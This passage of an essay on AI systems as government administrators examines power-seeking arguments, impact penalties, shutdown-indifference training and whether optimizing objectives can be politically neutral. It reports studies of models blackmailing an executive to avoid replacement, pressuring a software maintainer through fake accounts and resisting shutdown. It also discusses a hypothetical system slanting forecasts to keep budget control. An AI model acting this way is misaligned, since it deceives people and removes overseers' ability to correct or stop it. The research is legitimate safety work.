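The remaining bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which a new prize appears each day and taking a prize ends the game. Sia will probably not take the first prize, since it would have to be better than all the later ones. This game has the same structure as the toy model, with prizes in place of end states. But Gallow denies that a bias toward later choices is a bias toward survival. In another of his games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play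 Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Random desires will usually favor pulling the trigger, because so many plans begin that way. The example depends on treating each number of rounds as a separate outcome with its own random score, which few real objectives would do. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false.

A reader of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, offered a good reply to the fifty-fifty result. The result concerns pairs of complete plans, while instrumental convergence concerns all the plans that share a first step. In the toy model, a random agent is equally likely to prefer the shutdown state or any particular one of the other nine states, but because all nine require the agent to keep operating, the best plan begins with "keep operating" nine times in ten. In the same exchange, Gallow agreed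 that if an early step opens up more choices, more plans will begin with it, and that this favors the step. He added that plans for gaining power may also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the reader's example.

So random goals favor some first steps, though how strongly depends on the situation. Even a clear bias toward a choice may not make that choice likely. Gallow notes that people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

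### Some power and catastrophic power

Thorstad is mainly interested in whether AI might permanently disempower humanity. He argues that this conclusion requires many agents to pursue power so far that success would be an existential catastrophe. It isn't enough that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents would pursue some of it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

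One argument for the stronger claim is that designers may give a system the wrong goal. Thorstad accepts that this happens. In one experiment, an agent trained to minimize the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But he doubts that errors in more capable systems would be large enough to support the catastrophic conclusion, since language models interpret instructions far better than the simple programs in such examples.

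In his view, the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't explain why a system would try to disempower people either. A tendency to avoid shutdown might explain only why people could not stop a system that was already trying. He also criticizes the way the theorems count reward functions, using an imagined place called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, one of the theorems implies that most reward functions favor entering it.

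The toy model has the same weakness. Suppose the machine can shut down in 20 ways that differ only in the number left on its screen. If all 29 end states get independent random scores, the best one lies behind "shut down" about 69 percent of the time. If the count were a reliable guide, we could make machines safe by giving them a Dreamland to retire to. A sensible machine surely wouldn't care about the number on its screen, but anyone who makes that objection is relying on an assumption about the machine's goals instead of the count.

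Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions that nobody holds. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the scores he gives those two options would produce a robber's values, but that doesn't show he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options doesn't show it either, even though most ways of shuffling the longer list favor some crime.

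Defenders of the theorems can answer that the count was meant to represent our ignorance of what training will produce. In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to represent that ignorance more realistically by considering only goals that fit the rewards a system received in training. This helps answer the objection, but identifying those goals requires evidence about training. When people know the objective, they can more simply work out whether power would serve it, without counting goals.

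### What models do when influence would help

Thorstad offers an exchange with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as evidence that language models understand what people want. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about how it would act is weak evidence of how it will act during a task.

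Tests from the past two years have put models in situations where influence over a person would help. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and many of the models threatened to expose him. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. Most models still used blackmail when the company's aims matched their own, so reasoning about how to achieve an assigned goal may not fully explain the behavior. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. When the institute asked it about such an attack separately,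 the model often described it as harmful.

We can't infer from a few staged or unusual cases how often models behave this way in ordinary work. But these cases make it hard to argue that a system needs something like an animal's drive for dominance before it will try to get people to serve its goals.

### A vote on the budgets

The objections apply most strongly to the claim that almost any powerful AI would try to take over the world. Challenging the inference in Diella's speech requires only the much weaker claim that a system may compete for power when doing so would serve its particular objective.

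Return to the hospital system after it has gained control of the family doctors' budgets. The doctors object, and parliament is going to vote on whether to give the budgets back. The system prepares the forecasts that members will read before they vote. It could present them evenly, or it could lead with the patients who would wait longest and leave the doctors' case to an appendix. If it considers only its effect on waiting times, it will slant the forecasts when

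q · b > c

where b is the number of days that control of the budgets takes off the average wait, q is how much the slanted forecasts raise the probability of keeping control, and c is what slanting them costs, also in days of waiting. In the earlier example, b was 10. Suppose that q is 0.3 and that the effort of preparing the campaign adds one day to the average wait. The expected gain is three days, so the system slants the forecasts. If the cost were four days, perhaps because members might notice and cut its funding, it would present them evenly. The weight on power for its own sake, λ, is zero in both cases and does not appear in the inequality.

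This argument doesn't assume random goals, because the ministry wrote the objective and knows what it is. Dreamland doesn't undermine it either, since every harmless way of shutting down would leave patients waiting equally long. The term c already accounts for Gallow's point that power has drawbacks. The system also doesn't have to seek much power, and Thorstad does not deny that agents sometimes pursue a modest amount. He gives his other values as his reason for not robbing banks. The single-minded administrator that some people hope for would have no other values unless somebody added fairness or respect for parliament to its objective. A system built on a language model might acquire such scruples in training, but it would then be restrained by those values rather than by a lack of ambition.

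A system can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, and each would give way if another suggested something different. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't defer to one another, as when a parliament votes on a budget.

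Designers can try to prevent such contests by penalizing the system for gaining power, but they have to add that penalty explicitly, because an objective that leaves power out does not penalize gaining it. Without the penalty, the hospital system might fight for the budgets as hard as an ambitious minister would, and the family doctors would have good reason to see it as an opponent.

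## Power that is held without being sought

Suppose designers do add such a penalty and it works. The hospital system is then indifferent to power as a means as well as an end. Parliament is pleased with the system and puts it in charge of the family doctors' budgets anyway. The argument for expecting an unambitious ruler to be impartial is strongest here, because the system neither values power nor competes for it. But its designers had to make political choices to build it, and the people under its authority may still have reason to object.

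### A penalty for gaining or losing power

One way to build such a system is *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes the system for any action that changes how well it could pursue goals other than its own. Alexander Turner, who also led the work on the power-seeking theorems, and his colleagues proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) to limit the harm from badly specified objectives. A factory robot with a slightly wrong goal might break expensive equipment, and correcting the goal afterwards would not repair the equipment. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has told it what that is.

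Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the formula, written here with β for the weight on the penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − β · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The designer also supplies a list of other goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the system could collect on the i-th goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units the designer uses to measure these goals.

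The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. If only losses counted, a system facing shutdown could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on improves its prospects on nearly every goal.

Consider the hospital system's two plans again. Plan A rearranges the operating lists, and plan B takes over the budgets of family doctors and nursing homes. Suppose that the average wait is 70 days if the system does nothing, and that the three other goals are vaccinating children, filling nursing-home places and saving money. Treating each plan as a single action, and using invented numbers:

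| Option | Average wait (days) | Attainable scores on the other goals | Penalty / Scale | Total if β = 10 | Total if β = 30 | Total if β = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 70 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | −70 | −70 | −70 |
| Plan A | 60 | 9, 10, 12 | 0.1 | −61 | −63 | −72 |
| Plan B | 50 | 16, 17, 15 | 0.6 | −56 | −68 | −122 |

The system still takes the budgets under a light penalty, chooses plan A under a heavier one, and does nothing under a very heavy one. Turner's test agents behaved similarly. Reaching the goal earned them 1 point but ended the run, and with it any chance of pursuing other goals, so the penalty reduced their total to 1 − β. When β was above 1, they never reached the goal.

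In tests in small grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where it got stuck, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An agent with the full penalty avoided all these side effects, but a version that penalized only losses still disabled the switch. The other goals used in the penalty were random, and as few as five were enough. Turner later extended the method to more complex simulated environments, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the same formula. Turner does not present the method as a reliable way to stop AI systems from seeking power.

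### Doing nothing as a baseline

The penalty compares each action with a baseline, and Turner considered three. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent has a reason to stop things that were already happening. In one test, it blocked a moving pallet that was unrelated to its task. If the baseline is how the world would be if the agent had never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. In another test, agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to be destroyed. Turner therefore preferred the third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step.

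He notes that each baseline rests on an assumption about why the world suits the correct objective: somebody arranged it well at the start, processes already under way are arranging it, or people keep adjusting it in response to what the agent does. Such assumptions are reasonable in a factory, where the owner set up the machines for a purpose, but in a country, political parties disagree about whether the existing arrangement serves the right purpose.

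In a discussion of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post about an early version of the method, Turner said that impact is "with respect to the status quo". Sunstein criticized American courts for using this kind of baseline. Suppose that most surgeons work in the capital because a government put them there decades ago. Moving half of them to the mountains would change how well the system could achieve many goals, so it would incur a penalty, while leaving them where they are would incur none. With a large enough β, the system would preserve the capital's advantage, just as it would have preserved the mountains' advantage if the earlier government had favored them.

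Once a system holds authority, "doing nothing" is also hard to define. If the hospital system sets the yearly budget, its inaction could mean that last year's budget continues or that payments stop in January. A designer has to pick one, and the choice determines which spending counts as a change.

The formula would also discourage the system from handing the budgets back on its own initiative, because doing so would reduce what it could do. If parliament voted to take them back, the system could accept the vote without penalty, because it would lose the budgets even if it did nothing, and resisting would incur a large penalty. The method therefore makes a system passive about its power, but does not limit how much power people give it.

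### Whether a measure of impact can be free of values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any measure of impact can be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan, and still leave the system able to do useful work. The first two requirements are easy to meet together if the system doesn't have to be useful. For example, if a task can earn at most 1 point, a fixed penalty of 2 for doing anything at all keeps the system idle, and nobody needs to know what people value to set that penalty.

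Shah's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had cared enormously about human superiority at the game, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that permits AlphaGo seems to rely on people not caring that much. Shah acknowledged that he had not proved his claim, but he wanted anyone who proposed a measure to explain how it avoids the problem.

Turner's best reply was that human goals are not like that. A program can beat people at Go and still leave them able to do nearly everything they could before, including switching it off. Real catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue almost any goal, so a measure may be able to detect them without information about which goals people have. He also warned against declaring the problem impossible, because several objections to earlier measures had looked fatal until somebody found a way around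 them.

This reply works well for catastrophes, because an epidemic or a nuclear war ruins almost everyone's plans. It helps much less with ordinary politics. Closing a village maternity ward leaves the hospital system about as able as before to vaccinate children or save money, and the ministry could reopen the ward later, but the villagers may still think it the worst decision in years. For the closure to incur a large penalty, somebody would have to add the villagers' concerns to the list of other goals and decide how much they count. Choosing the goals at random doesn't avoid this, since a random goal can only be about things in the system's model of the world. So Shah's argument seems right about a system that governs, even if Turner is right about one that only has to avoid disaster.

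### Indifference to being shut down

A narrower approach is to make a system indifferent to how long it runs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent. Such an agent may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one. By "no preference", Thornley means that the agent chooses between them at random.

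The POST agent's lack of preference differs from a tie. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips to the mint may not create one, even if they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. For the POST agent, no improvement of any size creates a preference between histories of different lengths.

With some further assumptions about competent agents, Thornley proves that a POST agent never pays a cost merely to change how likely it is to be shut down at one time or another. He illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips and learns that people want to shut it down:

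| Choice | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips will resist shutdown. The POST agent compares the choices separately for each length of time it could run. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it runs for one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it runs for two, so it allows shutdown.

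The first tests, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, used simple agents in grid worlds. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, by reducing their reward when they kept choosing histories of the same length. Afterwards the models answered multiple-choice questions in which they could sacrifice points to make an early shutdown less likely. Training cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, sacrificing points was the most likely answer to more than half of the questions, and afterwards it almost never was. But Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when this would have improved its score at every length, so it may have learned a cruder rule than intended. Cullen and colleagues plan to test larger agents in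 more realistic environments.

The method can make an agent less useful. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a grid in which pressing a button lets the agent run for longer and collect more coins. A POST agent presses the button half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect. Thorstad compares it to someone who decides not to pay taxes because he will wish he hadn't paid whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison by arguing that the taxpayer prefers staying out of jail, whereas the POST agent doesn't prefer a longer history, so it isn't making the same mistake. This answers the charge of irrationality, but the agent's owner still ends up with fewer coins. A health ministry might accept such a loss in return for a system it could switch off.

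Thornley says it "hardly matters" which preferences the agent has between histories of the same length. He counts this as an advantage because even an agent with bad goals would allow shutdown. But it also means that the proposal doesn't specify which policies the agent should prefer. Two POST systems could differ over whether to put village or city patients first. The proposal also doesn't remove the system's interest in the budgets. If plans A and B both run for five years, a POST system will choose plan B because it prefers an average wait of 50 days to one of 60. The system is therefore indifferent to its own survival but not to power in general.

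### Kind masters

Now suppose that designers solve these problems and that everyone agrees with the system's objective. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people could still be unfree under such a system. He relies on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy whose leading contemporary defender is Philip Pettit. (It has nothing to do with the American party.)

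Republican philosophers define freedom as the absence of *domination*. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in certain choices the other can make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to serve the interests of the people affected, as they judge them. In Pettit's example, a horse whose rider lets it wander goes where it likes but isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. On the rival view, called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them.

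Sparrow applies this to a future AI far more intelligent than people and friendly to them. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify themselves in terms that citizens accept, and citizens have some way to stop them if they fail. Citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligent AI, even if it consulted them about everything. Sparrow expects that people would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, in case its attitude changed.

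Pettit's conditions concern what a powerful party can do, so a system can meet them without having wanted its power.

Sparrow assumes a machine that nobody could overrule, and the hospital system is nothing like that. But Pettit's definition covers "certain choices", and he thinks domination comes in degrees. If a patient cannot challenge the surgery date the system gives her, the system has some arbitrary power over an important part of her life, even if it has no power over anything else.

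Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. If it were, he argues, we should also hope that a perfectly good God doesn't exist. He then imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every civilization that might threaten its luxuries. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, while an AI that could might stop it. Luck thinks the future with the second AI is better, even though it contains more domination. Similarly, he argues, children are better off with parents who have power over them. On this view, people should want as much freedom as they can have while something with the right reasons remains able to stop them.

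Luck's example shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters. But in politics, citizens disagree about what the right reasons are, and somebody has to judge whether the AI is acting on them. If citizens can make that judgment and enforce it, they have the control that republicans ask for. Otherwise, they depend on the AI's judgment in the way Sparrow objects to. Luck is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

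### Constitutional limits and revocable authority

A more practical answer to Sparrow is to limit the system by law. Luck quotes the philosophers Samuel Arnold and John Harris, who hold that power is arbitrary insofar as no effective rules reliably give the people under it control over its use. A statute could confine the hospital system to scheduling, require it to give reasons for each postponement, and let a tribunal reverse its decisions. The system's power would then be much less arbitrary.

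Limits built into the software offer less protection. Sparrow doubts that anyone could permanently prevent a superintelligence from wanting to harm people, and he worries that a fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from what they want. To the further doubt that such a machine wouldn't count as an agent, Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. But even a limit that works perfectly leaves control with whoever wrote it. Pettit asks whether people can "more or less effectively contest the decision". A built-in limit helps with that only if patients can appeal to it and somebody other than the system rules on the appeal.

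Pettit gives some support to the idea of an incorruptible administrator. He wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he described. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit might have been more hopeful about an AI ruler than Sparrow is. Human officials often bend rules, and software that applied them faithfully would remove one source of arbitrary power. But Pettit's republic also gave citizens ways to challenge the rules.

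Parliament could also keep the right to switch the system off. Indifference to power is most useful here, because a right to revoke authority does little good if the system resists. Some earlier models resisted shutdown in an experiment that Thorstad describes. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen AI models solve math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the instructions told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behavior in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the result, and that the result is weak evidence about catastrophes.

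*ShutdownMod* (2026) makes such tests more systematic. It inserts shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and lets each agent check a digital signature to see whether the request came from an authorized operator. This is sensible because an agent that stopped for anyone would be easy to sabotage. But it gives the power to stop the agent to whoever holds the signing key. If only the health minister has it, patients who hate the system can get rid of it only by pressuring the minister. The right to shut the system down also becomes harder to use as hospitals come to depend on it. After ten years, parliament might still be legally free to switch it off, but the hospitals might have no staff left who know how to schedule surgery without it.

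### Whether domination needs a will

One objection is that software can't dominate anybody because it has no will. Pettit defines arbitrary power in terms of an agent's decision or judgment, and a later definition of his, which Luck quotes, requires the interference to be intentional. If the hospital system only computes which schedule scores highest, being subject to it may be more like being subject to the weather, which can ruin a farmer without dominating him.

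In most cases it is easy to find a person whose intentions are behind the software. An official who can rewrite its objective can use it to interfere in patients' lives, and the law can at least identify that official, as Albania's did when it made Rama responsible for Diella. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten republican liberty, which it defines as freedom from unaccountable power. These algorithms can influence what people think and do, and people have little power over them. That argument doesn't depend on whether an algorithm has intentions.

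The hard case is a system whose objective nobody can change, perhaps because the law forbids it or because no one understands the software any longer. Nobody dominates the patients if domination requires a will, but the system may dominate them if uncontrolled power is enough, as Arnold and Harris's account suggests. The choice of definition matters for political theory but makes little difference to a patient with a bad surgery date, who has nobody to complain to either way. She is in a similar position to citizens whose constitution has no amendment procedure and whose founders are dead.

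Suppose two countries install the same hospital system, with the same objective and the same indifference to power. In one, patients can appeal to a tribunal, auditors publish the system's mistakes, and parliament votes on the objective every year. In the other, the ministry keeps the objective secret and treats every schedule as final. Engineers would find no difference between the two systems. They could learn from the software whether it seeks power, but not whether anyone has to answer for the power it holds, because that depends on each country's institutions. Patients in the second country would need to change those institutions, even if the software were perfect.

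## Why an objective has to rank political outcomes

A parliament voting on the hospital system's objective might prefer an objective that takes no side on anything its members disagree about. Taken literally, this request would leave the system unable to choose between any two policies, and the proof is only a few lines long.

### What complete neutrality would require

An objective U gives each possible outcome a score. Suppose that outcomes can trade names, and call any such trade a *relabelling*, written π, so that π(x) is the outcome whose place x takes. Complete neutrality would mean that no relabelling changes any score:

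U(π(x)) = U(x), for every outcome x and every relabelling π

Pick any two outcomes, a and b, and consider the relabelling that swaps them and leaves the rest alone. Then π(a) = b, so

U(b) = U(π(a)) = U(a)

Because a and b could have been any pair, all outcomes have the same score, k. An option with uncertain outcomes therefore has an expected score of k too, so every option ties and the objective gives no reason to choose one over another. A ranking without numbers has the same problem. If it puts a above b, the swap puts b above a, and the only way to avoid the contradiction is to rank them equal.

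So an objective can't be neutral in this complete sense and still guide an optimizer. The system could draw lots or do nothing, but neither would follow from its objective, and both have political consequences. Doing nothing preserves the existing arrangement, and the odds in a lottery depend on how somebody lists the options. If the list contains five sites for a new hospital in the capital and one in the mountains, a fair draw has a five-in-six chance of putting the hospital in the capital.

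People who ask for a neutral administrator want it to ignore certain differences between outcomes. They don't want this kind of neutrality, which would make it indifferent between an epidemic and no epidemic. Somebody therefore has to specify which differences it should ignore.

### Swapping bidders and swapping tax rates

An objective can stay the same under some relabellings and still rank some outcomes above others. Suppose that a state wants to build a school at the lowest price, and that a firm called Alfa bids 9 million euros and a firm called Beta bids 10 million. If the names on the two bids are swapped, Beta wins at 9 million instead of Alfa. The objective gives these two results the same score and ranks both above paying 10 million. In general, two outcomes have to tie only if relabellings that leave the objective unchanged can turn one into the other.

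Auditors can test for this useful kind of neutrality. A tender fails the test if somebody has fixed the winner in advance, as prosecutors allege happened in Albania, because swapping the bidders' names then changes the price the state pays but not the firm that gets the contract.

The state still has to decide which differences between firms the objective must ignore. It should ignore a firm's name but probably not a conviction for fraud, so the score ought to change when a convicted firm trades places with an honest one. Whether the objective should consider that a firm is local, small or unionized is harder to say. If the objective ignores where firms are based, local builders may lose to cheaper foreign ones, and if it favors local firms, taxpayers may pay more. Political parties disagree about this, and the objective has to follow one view or another.

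Now suppose that one party wants an income tax of 20 percent and another wants 30 percent. The tax office can ignore taxpayers' names, so that two people with the same income pay the same amount, but this doesn't help the government choose the rate. To be as neutral between the parties as the tender is between the bidders, the objective would have to stay the same when the two rates are swapped, and then the rates would tie. A tender can ignore names and still rank bids by price, but the government can't ignore the difference between the rates when it has to choose one. The objective could rank the rates by their effects on revenue, jobs and incomes instead, but the parties also disagree about how much each of those matters.

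Even where an objective can ignore a political difference, the system may take sides as a means to its goal, as it might in the vote on the family doctors' budgets. Suppose the hospital system's objective ignores which party governs, but the system expects an average wait of 59 days under one party and 60 under the other. It then has some reason to help the first party win. Because the objective gives no weight to who governs, a one-day difference in the average wait is enough to determine which party the system favors.

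### Five choices that an objective fixes

In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue that when people turn a real decision into an optimization problem, specifying the objective "immediately invokes values judgements", and choosing the constraints and measurements involves more of them. For a system that governs, at least five choices matter: who counts, what to measure, how to combine gains and losses, how much weight to give the future, and what to forbid.

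An invented example shows how much depends on them. Three groups of equal size live under one government, which can adopt policy A, B or C. The numbers are each group's well-being under each policy.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 1 | **22** | 108 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 | **252** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

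Outcome A has the highest sum, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. None of these measures favors a group by name, since swapping any two groups' numbers leaves all three unchanged. They differ in how they compare one group's gain with another's loss. In a sum, a point counts the same whoever gets it. In a product, raising one group from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 6 to 12. The minimum depends only on the worst-off group.

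Economists often use a formula that covers all three:

W = Σᵢ (xᵢ^(1−ε) − 1) / (1 − ε)

Here xᵢ is the well-being of group i, and ε (epsilon) sets how much extra weight goes to those who have less. The formula ranks policies by the sum at ε = 0, by the product as ε approaches 1, and by the minimum when ε is very large. With the numbers above, it picks A until ε reaches about 0.36, then B until about 5.5, and C after that. The government could not determine which ε to use by getting better data about the three groups. People often cite a theorem by John Harsanyi in favor of adding, but the theorem does not specify the weights.

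The other four choices can change the result just as easily:

| Choice | Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | The government leaves out group 3, perhaps because its members are not citizens | All three rules pick A |
| What is measured | A new scale starts lower, which adds 10 points to every number | The product picks A instead of B |
| How much the future counts | Group 3 will live 30 years from now, and the government discounts its well-being each year | The product picks B at a discount rate of 3 percent and A at 4 percent |
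| What is forbidden | No group may fall below 3 | The sum picks B instead of A |

(For the discounting, the product becomes a sum of logarithms, which ranks the policies in the same way and lets group 3 have a smaller weight.)

Laufer and colleagues add that somebody also has to list the options. An optimization that sets a regulatory fine may treat the fine as a single number and leave out the question of who should set it. If the hospital system can only move surgeons around, it will never recommend a tax increase to hire more of them.

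Asking the public doesn't remove these choices. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, draws on work by Seth Baum to argue that methods for combining people's views seem unable to settle whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Baum's conclusion that designers make a moral choice when they set such rules, but suggests that the law can narrow that choice. Trustees already have legal duties, including impartiality among the people whose money they manage, and an AI system in a similar role could follow them too. This is a sensible way to move some of the choice from programmers to legislators and judges, who at least have some authority to make it.

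### Tax schedules for two definitions of welfare

Researchers at the software company Salesforce have tested what happens when an optimizer sets taxes. *The AI Economist* (2020) introduced their simulated economy, and Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) described it more fully in a paper with the same main title. Simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, and some workers earn more from building than others. At the start of each of ten simulated years, a planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers learn by trial and error how to get the most income for the least labor. The planner learns which tax rates produce the most welfare.

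Zheng and colleagues tried two definitions of welfare. One is average utility, with each worker weighted by the inverse of their income before tax, so a worker who earns 10 coins counts ten times as much as one who earns 100. They call this measure utilitarian, though a plain sum of utilities would count both workers equally. The other definition multiplies equality by productivity.

With four workers, the planner beat the economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known tax formula by 8 percent on the first objective and 12 percent on the second, and its tax schedules for the two objectives were similar. With ten workers, the gains were 2 percent and 8.6 percent. The two schedules then followed different patterns for incomes between 9 and 160 coins, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximized equality times productivity.

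The choice of objective also affected how the existing taxes compared. On the inverse-income measure, the Saez tax always did better than a stylized United States federal income tax. On equality times productivity, the federal tax often did better, especially with ten workers. Nobody can therefore use the simulation to rank the two taxes without first choosing a definition of welfare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about the planner's own schedules.

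Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy. They also warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system.

Newer projects use language models as planners. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner had the best overall result of four tax systems, including Saez's, because it improved equality without losing much productivity. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to 100 workers, with skills and biographies based on American census data. Its planner also weights utility by inverse income but, unlike Zheng and colleagues' planner, doesn't discount future welfare. In one version, workers lose utility when they are dissatisfied with their taxes. One biography describes an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, so taxing him heavily lowers the planner's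 score partly because of his political opinions. People would disagree about whether a government should count such resentment as a real loss of welfare or ignore it.

*The Human Utility Factor* (2026) extends this approach to AI policy, which it treats as maximizing a single measure of welfare under constraints. In its simulations, the amount of redistribution matters more than the pace of automation, and no amount of automation improves welfare until redistribution passes a certain level. The model may be right, but a party that opposes redistribution would have good reason to examine the formula before accepting the measure as neutral.

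### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

To avoid choosing a definition of welfare, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained a system to win votes (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*). In their game, four people receive coins in each of ten rounds. The "head" player always gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides the fund among the players.

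Koster and colleagues compared their system with three standard rules. Suppose the head player puts in 8 of 10 coins, and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 14 coins to 22.4, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Principle | Head player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 12.8 | 3.2 |
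| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 4.7 | 5.9 |

To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained another system to design a rule that would win those simulated players' votes. Real players tried this rule and one of the standard rules, then voted on which to use again. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it got 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not a reliable difference.

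The winning rule mostly paid people according to the fraction of their starting money they gave, which helped those who started with less at the expense of the head player. It paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. A second AI rule, trained on simulated players who only maximized their own earnings, went much further and neglected the head player when starting amounts were unequal. Real head players soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up worse off, and the first rule beat this one with 57.2 percent of the vote. So the richer player had some protection, probably from being able to withhold money that the others needed, which is a power a poor minority would not have.

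The method that Koster and colleagues used still has an objective, which is to win a majority of votes. They say it spares researchers from having to choose an objective for each new problem. It does spare them from choosing between, say, equality and productivity, and their rule was more popular than the ones that trained human players devised. But a majority vote counts each player once and ignores how much each one gains or loses. If the three groups in the earlier example voted between policies A and B, or between A and C, groups 1 and 2 would choose A each time, leaving group 3 with 1 point. Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government". They also acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest changing the objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. Somebody would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how much.

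### Boston's school start times

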